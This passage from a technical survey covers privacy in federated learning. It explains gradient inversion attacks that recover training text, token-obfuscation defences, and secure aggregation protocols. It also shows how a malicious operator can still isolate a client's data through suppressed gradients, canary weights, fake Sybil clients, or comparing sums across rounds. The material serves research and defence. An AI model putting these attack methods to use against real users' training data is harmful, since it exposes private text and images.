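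Dropping most of the gradient did not stop GRAB either. When the client kept only 1% of the entries, the model became much less accurate, but the attack still scored 85.9 on single sentences. The attacker can see which entries are missing and ignore them in the comparison.

**Updates to few weights.** Clients often adapt a large model by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze a weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product they add to $W$. If $A$ has $r$ columns, its gradient spans at most $r$ dimensions. Since $r$ is often as small as 8, an attacker who relies on the span test can handle only a few tokens.

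*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) avoids this restriction by using a malicious server. The server sends out a doctored pretrained model and doctored starting values for the added matrices, so that it can calculate the client's data directly from the update. The attack recovered both text and images with high fidelity. LoRA therefore does not protect against an operator willing to alter the model, though it still makes the span test much weaker for one that only watches.

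Frozen embedding tables, dropout and low-precision gradients are no longer reliable defences against a passive attacker. Repeated passes over the data also haven't protected clients that fine-tune with small steps. Large batches, strong noise and small trainable add-ons remain obstacles, especially in combination, and none of the three text attacks has been tested against all of them together. All of the attacks need an individual client's update. A server that sees only the sum of many clients' updates has a harder task, comparable to attacking one very large batch.

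### Replacing the words before training

A client can also change its text before computing the update. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called GHOST, which replaces every token with another that has a similar embedding but a different meaning. Even an attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly gets only the replacement text.

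GHOST collects up to 70 of a token's nearest neighbours among the embeddings and discards those that seem too close in meaning, such as other forms of the same word. It then tries the remaining candidates in each position and chooses the ones that change the model's internal calculations least from those for the original sentence. One sentence about a compromise that ended six months of stalled negotiations became "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions."

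Feng and colleagues tested the defence against DLG, GRAB, DAGER and two other attacks, always on one text at a time, which is the hardest case for a defender. No attack scored above 8 on ROUGE-1. The defence lowered DAGER's score on emails with GPT-2 from 100 to 4.

The loss in performance varies widely. The defence lowered BERT-base's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive from 92% to 82%, while strong gradient noise lowered it to 56%. The researchers measured text-generating models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama-2-7b's perplexity on emails rose from 3.42 to 5.64. Llama-2-13b's perplexity on news articles rose from 3.30 to 58.65, which would make the defence impractical for that model.

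The researchers did not test GHOST against SOMP or TIGER. This may matter less than it seems, because a better inversion attack would still recover only the replacement text. The greater danger is an attacker who can translate that text back into the original. Feng and colleagues tried five ways of doing this, giving the attacker the complete replacement text and exact knowledge of how GHOST worked, and the best reached a ROUGE-1 score of 29.

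They also argue theoretically that the original and replacement texts produce different gradients. But their theorem only gives an upper limit on the difference, so it does not show that the difference is large.

One of the five translation attempts used Llama-3.2-3B, trained to restore the original sentences. That model is small by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might guess more from context. In the example about negotiations, the words "concluded", "discouraged" and "tensions" already suggest the subject.

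## Secure aggregation: showing the server only the sum

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to compute the next model, and secure aggregation provides this sum without revealing any individual update. In the classic version, clients hide their updates by adding random numbers that cancel out when the server sums the results.

The server can still give more weight to clients with more data. Each client multiplies its update by its number of training examples and sends that number as one extra entry. The server learns the sum of the weighted updates and the total number of examples, then divides the first by the second.

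### What the server is allowed to learn

Suppose $n$ clients hold private vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The server should learn

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

and nothing about the individual vectors that it could not have worked out from $z$ alone. Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2023 survey, call this aggregator obliviousness. If some clients pass their secrets to the server, it can subtract their inputs from $z$, so the guarantee then covers only the sum of the other clients' inputs.

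Cryptographers prove such guarantees with a simulator, a program that receives only the sum and must produce a fake record of everything the server saw. If nobody can feasibly tell the fake from a real record, the real messages gave the server nothing useful beyond the sum.

Under this definition, the server may learn anything the sum reveals, which can be a lot even when the protocol works perfectly. The server may also read the new weights. Hiding them from the server requires another method, such as homomorphic encryption with keys that the clients hold.

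### Masks that cancel out

Three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. They do all arithmetic modulo 100, which means that they add or subtract 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: $s_{12} = 20$, $s_{13} = 41$ and $s_{23} = 66$. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask, and the other subtracts it:

$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= 5 + 20 + 41 = 66 \\ y_2 &= 7 - 20 + 66 = 53 \\ y_3 &= 9 - 41 - 66 = -98 \equiv 2 \pmod{100} \end{aligned}$$

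The server receives 66, 53 and 2. They add up to 121, or 21 modulo 100, which is the sum of 5, 7 and 9.

The three messages are equally consistent with any other inputs that have the same sum. For instance, if the clients had held 1, 10 and 10, masks of 20, 45 and 63 would have produced the same messages. For every set of inputs that adds up to 21, there are 100 sets of masks that produce these messages, one for each possible value of $s_{12}$, so the messages don't favor one set of inputs over another.

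If client 1 reveals its masks to the server, $s_{23}$ still hides the other two clients' values, and the server learns only that they sum to 16. If two clients collude with the server, they expose the third client's value, but no protocol that reveals the sum could prevent this.

Real updates contain fractions and negative numbers, so clients first convert them to whole numbers. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) limits the size of each hospital's update, maps every entry to a whole number of at most $2^{22}$, about 4.2 million, and adds the results modulo $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion. The largest experiment has 70 clients, whose entries add up to at most 294 million, so the total never wraps around.

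### Why one mask is not enough

Phones often lose their connection. Suppose client 3 disappears after agreeing on its masks but before sending its message. The server adds 66 and 53 and gets 19 modulo 100, though the two remaining inputs add up to 12. The difference comes from $s_{13}$ and $s_{23}$, which client 3's message would have cancelled.

The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for those masks, but they might drop out too, and the server would then need another round of recovery. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by having every client split the secret key behind its masks into shares in advance and give one to each of the other clients.

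Clients use Shamir secret sharing. To share the secret 5 so that any two people can recover it, a client could draw the line $f(x) = 5 + 3x$ and hand out the points $f(1) = 8$, $f(2) = 11$ and $f(3) = 14$. Any two points determine the line, and so the secret $f(0) = 5$, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. To require $t$ points instead of two, the client uses a polynomial of degree $t-1$. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime.

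With $s_{13}$ and $s_{23}$ recovered, the server subtracts 107 from its total and gets the correct sum, 12. But client 3 may only have been slow. If its message, 2, now arrives, the server can add the same 107 and get 109, which is 9 modulo 100. The server has then learned client 3's private input, even though everyone followed the protocol. A malicious server can do this deliberately by accepting client 3's message and telling the other clients that client 3 dropped out.

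Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a second mask that it shares with nobody. Let these self-masks be 11, 58 and 30, so that the messages become 77, 11 and 32. If client 3 disappears, the survivors help the server remove the self-masks of clients 1 and 2 and the pairwise masks of client 3:

$$77 + 11 - (11 + 58) - (41 + 66) = -88 \equiv 12 \pmod{100}$$

If client 3's message arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks, but it is left with $9 + 30 = 39$ and does not know the 30. The 9 stays hidden as long as the other clients never help the server remove both kinds of mask from the same client.

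### The protocol round by round

A mask must be as long as the update it hides. For the 19.8-megabyte language model, a client in a group of 500 would have to exchange 9.9 gigabytes of masks with the others. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed, and both expand it with a pseudorandom generator $G$, which always turns a given seed into the same long string of random-looking numbers. The clients cannot contact each other directly, so the server relays all their messages.

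1. Each client generates two key pairs and sends the public keys to the server, which forwards them. One pair is for masks, and the other is for encrypting messages to other clients. Any two clients can now compute a common seed $s_{uv}$ by the same kind of key exchange that TLS uses.
2. Each client $u$ picks a random seed $b_u$ for its self-mask. It splits both $b_u$ and its private masking key into shares, one of each for every client, and encrypts the shares so that the server can deliver them but not read them.
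3. Each client masks its update $x_u$ and uploads the result:

$$y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} G(s_{uv}) - \sum_{v < u} G(s_{uv}) \pmod R$$

4. The server tells the clients whose updates arrived. If the design has to withstand a malicious server, each client signs this list and checks that at least $t$ clients signed the same one.
5. For every client on the list, the others send their shares of $b_u$. For every client that dropped out after the second step, they send their shares of its masking key. The server rebuilds the seeds, subtracts the masks and obtains the sum.

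The protocol produces a result if at least $t$ clients stay until the end. If fewer remain, the server must abandon the round and learns nothing about anyone's update.

### How many clients may collude

A server that collects $t$ shares of both of a client's secrets can unmask that client's update. An honest-but-curious server never requests shares of both, so it can get shares of the other secret only from colluding clients, and the update stays hidden as long as fewer than $t$ clients collude.

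A malicious server can tell some clients that client $u$ dropped out and others that it did not. Each honest client gives up one kind of share, while each of the $n_C$ colluders gives up both. The server can then collect at most $(n - n_C) + 2n_C = n + n_C$ shares belonging to $u$, and it needs $2t$ of them, so the protocol requires

$$2t > n + n_C$$

If no clients collude, $t$ must be more than half the number of clients. Setting $t$ just above two thirds of the clients tolerates collusion by nearly a third of them. In a group of 500, for example, $t = 334$ tolerates 166 colluders or 166 dropouts, and the sum contains the updates of at least 168 honest clients.

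The signed list prevents the server from showing different clients different lists and combining their answers to rebuild more secrets than any one list would allow. Under the same condition on $t$, two different lists cannot both collect enough signatures.

None of this helps if the server made up the other clients. It could send a phone its own public keys under 499 invented names, receive every share the phone sends, and unmask the update. In the malicious case, Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a public-key infrastructure, an independent directory where each client registers a key for others to check its signatures. Without it, the server has to behave honestly when it first distributes the keys.

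The strength of the guarantee then depends on who runs the directory. Hospitals can probably exchange keys through their lawyers, but the operator's own software usually determines whom a phone trusts. A directory also prevents only impersonation, so an operator can still register a thousand phones of its own with valid keys and have them collude with it.

### The cost of masking everyone with everyone

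Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that, with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries each, the protocol makes a client transfer 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from giving each entry 26 bits, so that the sum of all the clients' values fits. Keys and shares account for about 0.11 of the 1.73.

Dropouts are much more expensive for the server. The researchers timed a single-threaded prototype on vectors of 100,000 entries:

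| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

When 50 of 500 clients drop out, the server has to regenerate the mask between each of them and each of the 450 remaining clients, 22,500 masks in all. If nobody drops out, it regenerates only 500 self-masks.

*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduces this overhead by having each client exchange masks and shares with only a few neighbours. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of $n$, the number of clients. If each client had 20, the same 50 dropouts would leave at most 1,000 masks to regenerate. In the honest-but-curious setting, the protocol can support a billion clients with the same overhead per client as the older protocol had with a thousand. *Communication-Computation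 Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) independently proposed a similar change using randomly chosen neighbours, but its overhead per client grows faster, in proportion to $\sqrt{n \log n}$.

The choice of neighbours affects privacy. If clients 1 and 2 shared masks only with each other, and clients 3 and 4 did the same, the server could add up each pair separately and learn two sums instead of one. A client whose neighbours all collude with the server has no secret pairwise masks left. The network of honest clients therefore has to stay connected after colluders and dropouts are removed. Bell and colleagues' design ensures this with very high probability.

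A malicious server that knows who shares masks with whom could split the network by declaring certain clients lost. Rajabi and Toorani implement a version of the design with safeguards against this. Clients choose their own neighbours, the server commits to a single list of public keys before they choose, and neighbours acknowledge each other with signed messages. These safeguards made each round slower in their tests with 10 to 70 simulated hospitals.

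Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, includes both protocols, so engineers don't have to write them from scratch. Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols* calls them SecAgg and SecAgg+.

### Waiting for ten thousand phones

Secure aggregation still needs several rounds even with more efficient masks. A client cannot mask its update until it knows which other clients are taking part, so clients that arrive early have to wait for later ones. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a service where ten suitable phones check in every second. Gathering 10,000 takes almost 17 minutes, and by then some of the first phones have gone offline.

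*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reduces waiting in training runs that compute many sums in a row. Clients send one message per sum, and a small committee of clients helps the server remove the masks. But every client still needs a registered key, and the protocol fixes each round's participants in advance. This suits a fixed group of hospitals better than phones that join when their owners plug them in.

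In Willow, a client can arrive at any time, send one message and leave. It doesn't need to know who else is taking part, because it encrypts its update in such a way that both the ciphertexts and the keys can be added up. Suppose the three clients encrypt 5, 7 and 9 by adding the secret keys 31, 84 and 12 modulo 100:

| | Input | Key | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Client 2 | 7 | 84 | 91 |
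| Client 3 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 21 | 27 | 48 |

The server adds the ciphertexts and gets 48. If somebody tells it that the keys add up to 27, it can subtract and learn that the inputs add up to 21, without learning any individual key.

In this toy version, the key is as long as the message. Willow uses a lattice-based method in which a short key can encrypt a long update. Leaving out some detail, a client with input $x_i$ computes

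$$c_i = a k_i + t e_i + x_i \pmod q$$

Here $a$ is public and random, $k_i$ is the client's secret key, $e_i$ is a small random error, and $t$ is a number larger than any entry of the final sum. Adding the ciphertexts gives

$$\sum_i c_i = a \sum_i k_i + t \sum_i e_i + \sum_i x_i \pmod q$$

Once the server knows $\sum k_i$, it can subtract the first term. It then takes the remainder after division by $t$, which removes the errors and leaves the sum of the inputs.

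### A committee that unlocks only the total

The server must learn the sum of the keys but no individual key. Willow uses a committee of decryptors for this, which might be a hundred clients, a few servers or a second company. Each member generates a key pair, and the members' public keys add up to one public key for the committee. Each client encrypts $k_i$ with that key and sends the result with $c_i$.

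The second encryption method is also additive, so the server can combine all the encrypted keys into an encryption of $\sum k_i$. It sends only this encrypted sum to the committee. Each member partly decrypts it, and the server combines the partial decryptions. The members hold shares of one another's private keys in case some go offline. Their work does not depend on the length of the update, because they handle only the short keys.

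The clients' privacy now depends on the committee. If most of its members collude with the server, they can decrypt any client's key and then that client's update. Bell-Clark and colleagues leave open how to choose the members, but users get little protection if the operator fills the committee with its own machines.

**An attack by one dishonest client.** Additive encryption would also let a single client betray another. Suppose clients 1 and 2 have sent encryptions of their keys, 31 and 84. An attacker who works with the server can add these ciphertexts together and negate the result without decrypting anything. This gives an encryption of $-115$, or 85 modulo 100, and the attacker submits it as its own key. Client 3 then sends an encryption of 12. The committee decrypts the total:

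$$31 + 84 + 85 + 12 = 212 \equiv 12 \pmod{100}$$

This is client 3's key. The server subtracts it from client 3's ciphertext, 21, and learns the private input, 9.

Willow prevents this by requiring each client to send a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the client knows the key it encrypted without revealing anything about the key. The attacker doesn't know the number 85, so it cannot produce the proof. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) later found a gap in Willow's original security argument. To rule out the attack, the proofs need a stronger property called simulation extractability, which roughly means that seeing other clients' proofs does not help an attacker forge one.

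A malicious server could send the committee one client's encrypted key instead of the total, or count the same client many times. Willow's stronger version adds verifiers, who may be the same people as the decryptors. They check every client's proof, confirm that no client appears twice, and sign the encrypted total only if it matches the contributions. The decryptors decrypt only totals that the verifiers have signed. Verifiers handle no secrets, so Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest that an enclave could also do this job. A system that Google built in 2026 combines secure aggregation with enclaves more fully.

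For a vector of 100,000 entries, a Willow client uploads 494 kilobytes. Encryption takes 8.5 milliseconds and the proof takes up to 1.8 seconds, but the client can prepare the proof before it has an update to send. The server takes up to 407 milliseconds to check each proof, while all of the server's work in Flamingo takes about 2.5 milliseconds per client. But Willow's server can check many proofs at once without making any phone wait. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that the computation for a million clients would cost less than 50 cents at 2024 cloud prices.

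The change of cryptography also matters for messages stored today. Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype uses elliptic curves to agree on seeds, so a server that kept a round's messages could recover the masks with a future quantum computer. Willow hides its keys and updates with lattices instead. But its lattice blocks range in size from 2,048 to 16,384, compared with 256 for ML-KEM, so cryptographers' November 2026 reassurance about ML-KEM does not automatically extend to Willow.

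### Making the committee's work smaller

Willow's verifiers check every client, so their work grows in proportion to the number of clients. At 407 milliseconds per client, one processor would need about 38 days to check 8 million clients. Hafezi and colleagues replace these checks with a proof that the server extends as it adds contributions. Each extension confirms the newest step and all earlier ones, so the committee checks only the final proof. For 8 million clients, that proof is smaller than 60 kilobytes and takes less than a second to check. The server also stores 4 bytes per client instead of 1.5 kilobytes, which reduces its records from 12 gigabytes to 32 megabytes.

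*Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the traffic between the server and the committee by using batched threshold encryption, which lets a committee unlock a whole batch of ciphertexts with one short message. The committee's computation and its traffic with the server stay constant regardless of the number of clients or the length of their updates. With 1,024 clients, the server sends the committee over 100 times less data than in Flamingo or Willow, and the committee sends back over 300 times less. The reduction matters most when the committee members are phones.

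*DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) gives the committee more work so that other clients do less. Each client splits its whole update into shares and sends one to each committee member, so every member receives data from every client. The members add up the shares they receive, and the server combines their totals into the sum of the updates. Ordinary clients need no masks or special encryption for their updates. With 100,000 clients, 100,000 entries per update and 5G connections, *DisAgg* was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier one-message protocol. It protects against an honest-but-curious server.

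*TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) addresses Willow's vulnerability to Sybil attacks, which a faster committee would not fix. Willow does not require clients to register keys. This makes it practical for phones, but it also lets the server create fake clients that can supply valid proofs. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding noise to limit what the server learns. Madathil and colleagues argue that Willow therefore offers differential privacy at best, instead of fully hiding each input.

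In TACITA, clients sign their encrypted inputs, and the server has to show that the total contains only signed contributions. Each client still sends just one message, whose size does not depend on the number of participants. Unlike Willow, TACITA requires a public-key infrastructure for all clients. This requirement is reasonable for a consortium of banks, but it achieves much less when a phone maker controls both the key directory and the server. In that case, noise may be the more dependable protection.

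### Hiding a poisoned update

A server that cannot see individual updates cannot easily reject poisoned ones, which clients have manipulated to damage the model or plant a backdoor. If client 3 submits 60 instead of 9, the server receives a sum of 72 and cannot tell which client inflated it. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes the usual defences, in which the server takes the median of each entry instead of the average, discards the highest and lowest values, or chooses the updates closest to one another. All of these require the server to compare individual updates.

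Bonawitz and colleagues left this problem open. They expected the server to detect an absurd total and repeat the round with other clients, but a client that only doubled its real values would be hard to catch. They considered asking clients to prove that their inputs were within range, but estimated that even one such proof would take more resources than the rest of the protocol.

Proofs have since become much more efficient. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025), each client proves that the overall length of its update and its largest entry are within set limits. The server can leave out clients whose proofs fail and still compute the sum for the rest. The protocol always takes 3 rounds, whereas the best earlier one with the same guarantee needs more than 10 for 1,000 clients. Dropouts and dishonest clients must together make up less than a third of the group, and the protocol protects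 privacy only from an honest-but-curious server.

Such a limit, if set below 60, would stop the client that sent 60. It would not stop a client that sends a false value within the permitted range, and some poisoning attacks make only small changes to avoid detection. Many colluding clients can also push the model in the same direction while each stays under the limit.

The server can regain some ability to identify malicious clients by looking at sums over smaller groups. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes FedGT, which borrows from group testing, a way to find a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server puts clients into overlapping groups, learns one sum per group, and flags clients as suspect if their groups' sums look abnormal.

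But too many overlapping groups would undo the protection. If the server learned the sum for each pair of the original three clients, it would have $5 + 7 = 12$, $5 + 9 = 14$ and $7 + 9 = 16$. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 10, which is twice client 1's input. The server has to use fewer groups than there are clients, and even then each sum hides a client among fewer others than a sum over all clients would.

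## What the operator can still learn from a sum

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Its security proofs assume that the server cannot influence what honest clients put into that sum. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese point out in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) that this assumption fails in federated learning, because each client computes its update from weights the server sent. A malicious operator can choose weights that make the sum expose one client's update. The attack doesn't break the cryptography, so it would work even against a perfect protocol.

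An operator can also fill a round with fake clients, or compare the sums from many rounds. In November 2026, researchers showed that an attacker who follows the protocol can sometimes recover whole sentences from an aggregate.

### Silencing every client but one

In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues call gradient suppression, the server sends the real weights to one target client and altered weights to the others. The altered weights make the other clients' updates zero, whatever data they hold.

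Take the three clients who held 5, 7 and 9, with the masks 20, 41 and 66. Clients 1 and 2 receive altered weights, so they now have only 0 to send:

$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= 0 + 20 + 41 = 61 \\ y_2 &= 0 - 20 + 66 = 46 \\ y_3 &= 9 - 41 - 66 \equiv 2 \pmod{100} \end{aligned}$$

The server adds the messages and gets 109, or 9 modulo 100, which is client 3's value. Adding another 5,000 silenced clients would not change the result. The server can then run gradient inversion on the target's update as if there were no secure aggregation.

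Silencing a client is easy in networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the server sets all of a neuron's weights to 0 and its bias to −1, the neuron outputs zero for every input. Small changes to its weights then don't change the loss, so their gradient is zero. A layer made of such neurons is called dead. In a simple network, making the first layer dead and keeping the later biases at or below zero makes nearly all of the client's gradients zero. Federated averaging doesn't prevent this, because the gradient is zero at every local step and the weights never change.

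The silenced clients can notice this, because an honest model almost never produces an all-zero update. If they all refuse to continue, too few clients remain and the protocol stops. But the target sees nothing unusual, and the server could make the attack less obvious by sending the other clients well-trained weights, which produce small gradients, and sending the target untrained weights, which produce a large gradient that dominates the sum.

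### A signal in two weights

The canary-gradient attack, also by Pasquini and colleagues, is much harder to spot. The operator can use it to answer a yes-or-no question about the target's data, such as whether a particular photo is in it.

The server first trains part of the network so that one channel activates only when that photo passes through. If the photo is in the target's batch, the channel's weights receive a nonzero gradient. The other clients get a slightly altered model in which those weights always receive a zero gradient. The sum's entries for those weights therefore come from the target alone, while all the other entries mix everyone's data as usual.

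Pasquini and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and used two weights, about 0.0007% of the model, to check whether the photo was present. The server needs some images of the same general kind to train the detector, but they can come from a different dataset. The attack never missed the photo when it was present, but it raised some false alarms, typically for images that resembled the target. Accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst configuration.

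A client that checks for an all-zero update would not detect the canary. Trained networks often produce many zero gradients naturally, so two more look normal. The operator can also test for other properties, or use different weights to test several clients in the same round.

*LOKI* (2023) extends customised models to large-scale reconstruction. Its malicious server recovered 76% to 86% of all the images from one round of federated averaging, and the attack works with hundreds of clients under secure aggregation.

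### Checking that everyone received the same model

These attacks depend on sending different weights to different clients, so the clients can defend themselves by comparing what they received. Each client signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights it received, and the server passes the signed hashes to the other clients. The signatures prevent the server from replacing the hashes. If any two hashes differ, the clients stop. This check normally adds a round of messages, although the clients can sometimes combine it with the exchange of masking keys.

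Pasquini and colleagues also propose a check that needs no extra messages. Each pair of clients could compute its mask from the shared seed and the weights they received, so that the mask cancels only if their weights match. Suppose clients 1 and 2 use the altered weights and still get 41 and 66 as their masks with client 3, while client 3 uses the real weights and gets 17 and 80. Client 3 sends $9 - 17 - 80 \equiv 12$, and the server's total is $61 + 46 + 12 \equiv 19$. The server cannot recover the 9 because it doesn't know how much the uncancelled masks added to the total.

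Other designs adapt the check to different settings. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), several intermediate servers each pass on a code computed from the weights, and a client leaves if the codes disagree. The protocol by Sun and colleagues hides the weights from the clients, so nobody can compare them directly. Instead, committees that hold encoded shares of the weights test whether all the shares represent the same model, without revealing it.

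None of these checks helps if the server sends the same altered model to everybody. *Scale-MIA* (2023) describes an attack that alters the global model's parameters and reconstructs a large batch from the aggregate, without first isolating a client. Consistency checks also don't suit systems that give clients different weights for legitimate reasons. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues mention two such cases in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025): personalised training, and asynchronous training, where clients start at different times and so work from different versions.

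A stricter check would prove that the weights are the true result of the previous round. Suimon and colleagues consider such proofs secure but computationally demanding. Clients could instead look for suspicious weights, but a phone that joins only occasionally has little information about what the weights should look like.

Suimon and colleagues' own defence reveals an entry of the sum only if at least $t$ clients contributed a nonzero value to it. Clients put an extra mask on their nonzero entries, and a group of helpers releases the masks only for entries that reach the threshold. If the server misreports how many clients contributed, the masks it receives don't match and the entry stays hidden. This would block both gradient suppression and the two-weight canary.

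However, the design counts nonzero values, so a server could still pass the check by making the other clients' entries tiny instead of zero. The design also reveals to the server which entries each client changed. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor leak and protect only selected fully connected layers, which make up 5% to 40% of an update. If the same method were applied to a language model's embedding table, it would reveal which words each person typed.

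### One real client among invented ones

In a Sybil attack, the operator replaces real clients with fake ones it controls, so it doesn't need to silence the real ones. A consistency check is useless against this because the fake clients will confirm whatever the operator tells them to.

According to *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), the operator needs enough devices of its own to fill a round, control over who takes part, and, for the best results, the ability to alter the weights. These powers are substantial, but a company that runs federated learning usually has them. Google researchers once placed 189 devices of their own among those of the real users training the company's Android keyboard, for a research project. A few colluding employees might also be able to carry out the attack,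 because often only two or three people need to approve a change to a company's code. They could attack in a handful of rounds and train normally in the rest.

The researchers tested rounds of 50 clients with 20 images each and varied how many of the clients were real:

| Real clients, including the target | Target's images recovered separately |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
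| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

These clients also added noise to their updates, but in an amount that assumed everyone else would do the same. If $M$ clients share the work of adding noise with variance $\sigma^2c^2$, each one adds only

$$\frac{\sigma^2 c^2}{M-1}$$

With 100 clients, the target's own noise has about 1% of the intended variance, and the invented clients add none. The server can further reduce the noise's effect by choosing weights that make the same image recoverable from many neurons, up to 70 out of 1,000 in one test, and then averaging the noisy copies.

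**Proving that clients are real.** A proof that every client computed its update correctly would not prevent this attack, just as a key directory would not. Boenisch and colleagues point out that the server could have its own devices compute honest updates and then subtract them from the sum. An operator can also buy phones, and a proof that each client is a genuine phone would not show who controls it.

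A more promising approach is to stop the server from choosing the participants. Suimon and colleagues assume that a public source of randomness picks each round's clients. If the operator controls 1% of the registered devices, the chance that it controls all 49 of the other clients in a target's round of 50 is about $0.01^{49}$, or $10^{-98}$. But if it registers enough devices to control 90%, the chance is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6% per round, and training can take thousands of rounds. Random selection therefore still requires an independent party to limit who can register.

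### Comparing the sums from many rounds

Groups can also overlap across rounds. Suppose the same three clients join in different combinations: 1 and 2 in the first round, 1 and 3 in the second, 2 and 3 in the third, and all three in the fourth. The operator then sees the sums 12, 14, 16 and 21. If the operator knows who took part in each round and the clients' values haven't changed, it can again work out each client's value.

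*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that the server can sometimes work out from the sums alone which clients contributed to each one. In this example, the first three sums add up to twice the fourth: $12 + 14 + 16 = 2 \times 21$. Real updates have thousands of entries, and the same relation would hold in every entry. Each client's attendance can be written as a row of four digits, with a 1 for each sum it contributed to and a 0 for each it missed. Provided that no client's update is a combination of the others', the first three digits of each client's row must also add up to twice the fourth. Of the 15 possible rows with at least one 1, only 1101, 1011 and 0111 meet this condition, and these are the three clients' true records.

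With hundreds of clients there are far too many records to try, so Lam and colleagues narrow the search using statistics on how often each phone trains, which operators often collect to avoid draining its battery. A count for every ten rounds makes the search practical and also connects each record to a particular phone.

When each client joined a tenth of the rounds, the attack recovered every attendance record for 1,024 clients after 2,048 rounds, but none after 1,024 rounds. The server needs at least as many rounds as clients, since otherwise it has fewer equations than unknowns.

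The attack works best if the server cheats mildly by sending the same weights each round, so that a client's update stays roughly constant. Lam and colleagues also tried it on normal training, with 100 clients, 200 rounds and a learning rate of 0.001. The attack recovered all the records when clients made one pass over their data per round, but none when they made 32. At a learning rate of 0.01, it usually failed.

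This attack is a danger when a fixed population of clients takes turns participating. Phones that take part only once are safe from it, and so are hospitals that all join every round, because their membership never changes and the attacker has nothing to subtract. Collecting fewer statistics helps only if the attacker can't otherwise learn who was present, and a server operator can usually see which clients connect.

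*Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) instead changes how the server selects clients, so that no combination of rounds can isolate a sum over fewer than $T$ of them. For example, if clients 1 and 2 always join together, the server can learn their total but not their separate values. The guarantee assumes that the server follows the selection rule. A malicious server could claim that client 2 had dropped out. Even an honest dropout would separate the pair unless the system also discarded client 1's update.

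A passive attacker may be able to learn about a client without recovering its whole update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that combines simple measurements of the sums over many rounds to infer, for instance, whether a given client trained on a given record.

### Recovering sentences from an honest average

The attack in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) needs only one round. The attacker is an honest-but-curious client, which follows the protocol and receives the same weights as every other client before and after the round.

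1. The client divides the change in the weights by the learning rate to get the average gradient $G$. It knows its own gradient $G_{\text{adv}}$, so with $c$ clients in the round it can calculate the average for the others:

$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{adv}}}{c-1}$$

2. It finds which tokens the others used from the nonzero rows of the embedding table.
3. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens, favouring fluent ones. The gradient of the model's output layer also helps, because it carries traces of the contexts in which each token came next.
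4. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and looks for it in $R$. To accept a sentence, it must find matching contributions from at least three different tokens, all at about the same strength.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from $R$ and searches the remainder again, until a pass finds nothing new.

The subtraction matters because the gradients of some sentences mask those of others. In one test, four clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences. Seven more passes recovered another 49, and every token in all 100 was correct.

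That batch held up to 2,048 tokens, far above DAGER's limit, which for this model is the hidden dimension of 768. DAGER recovered no complete sentence in these experiments. With up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, with 100% precision, meaning every sentence their attack accepted was genuine. Their attack can exceed DAGER's limit because it uses a wider layer of the network and depends on the number of different tokens, so a word that occurs fifty times counts once.

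The researchers also used Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, with between 4 and 32 clients contributing to the average. Several conditions favoured the attacker:

- The clients trained all of the model's weights, without dropout, and the server took a plain average.
- All three models process attention and their other main calculation side by side, which makes the gradients easier to separate. On GPT-2, which does not, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, of which only 38 were correct.
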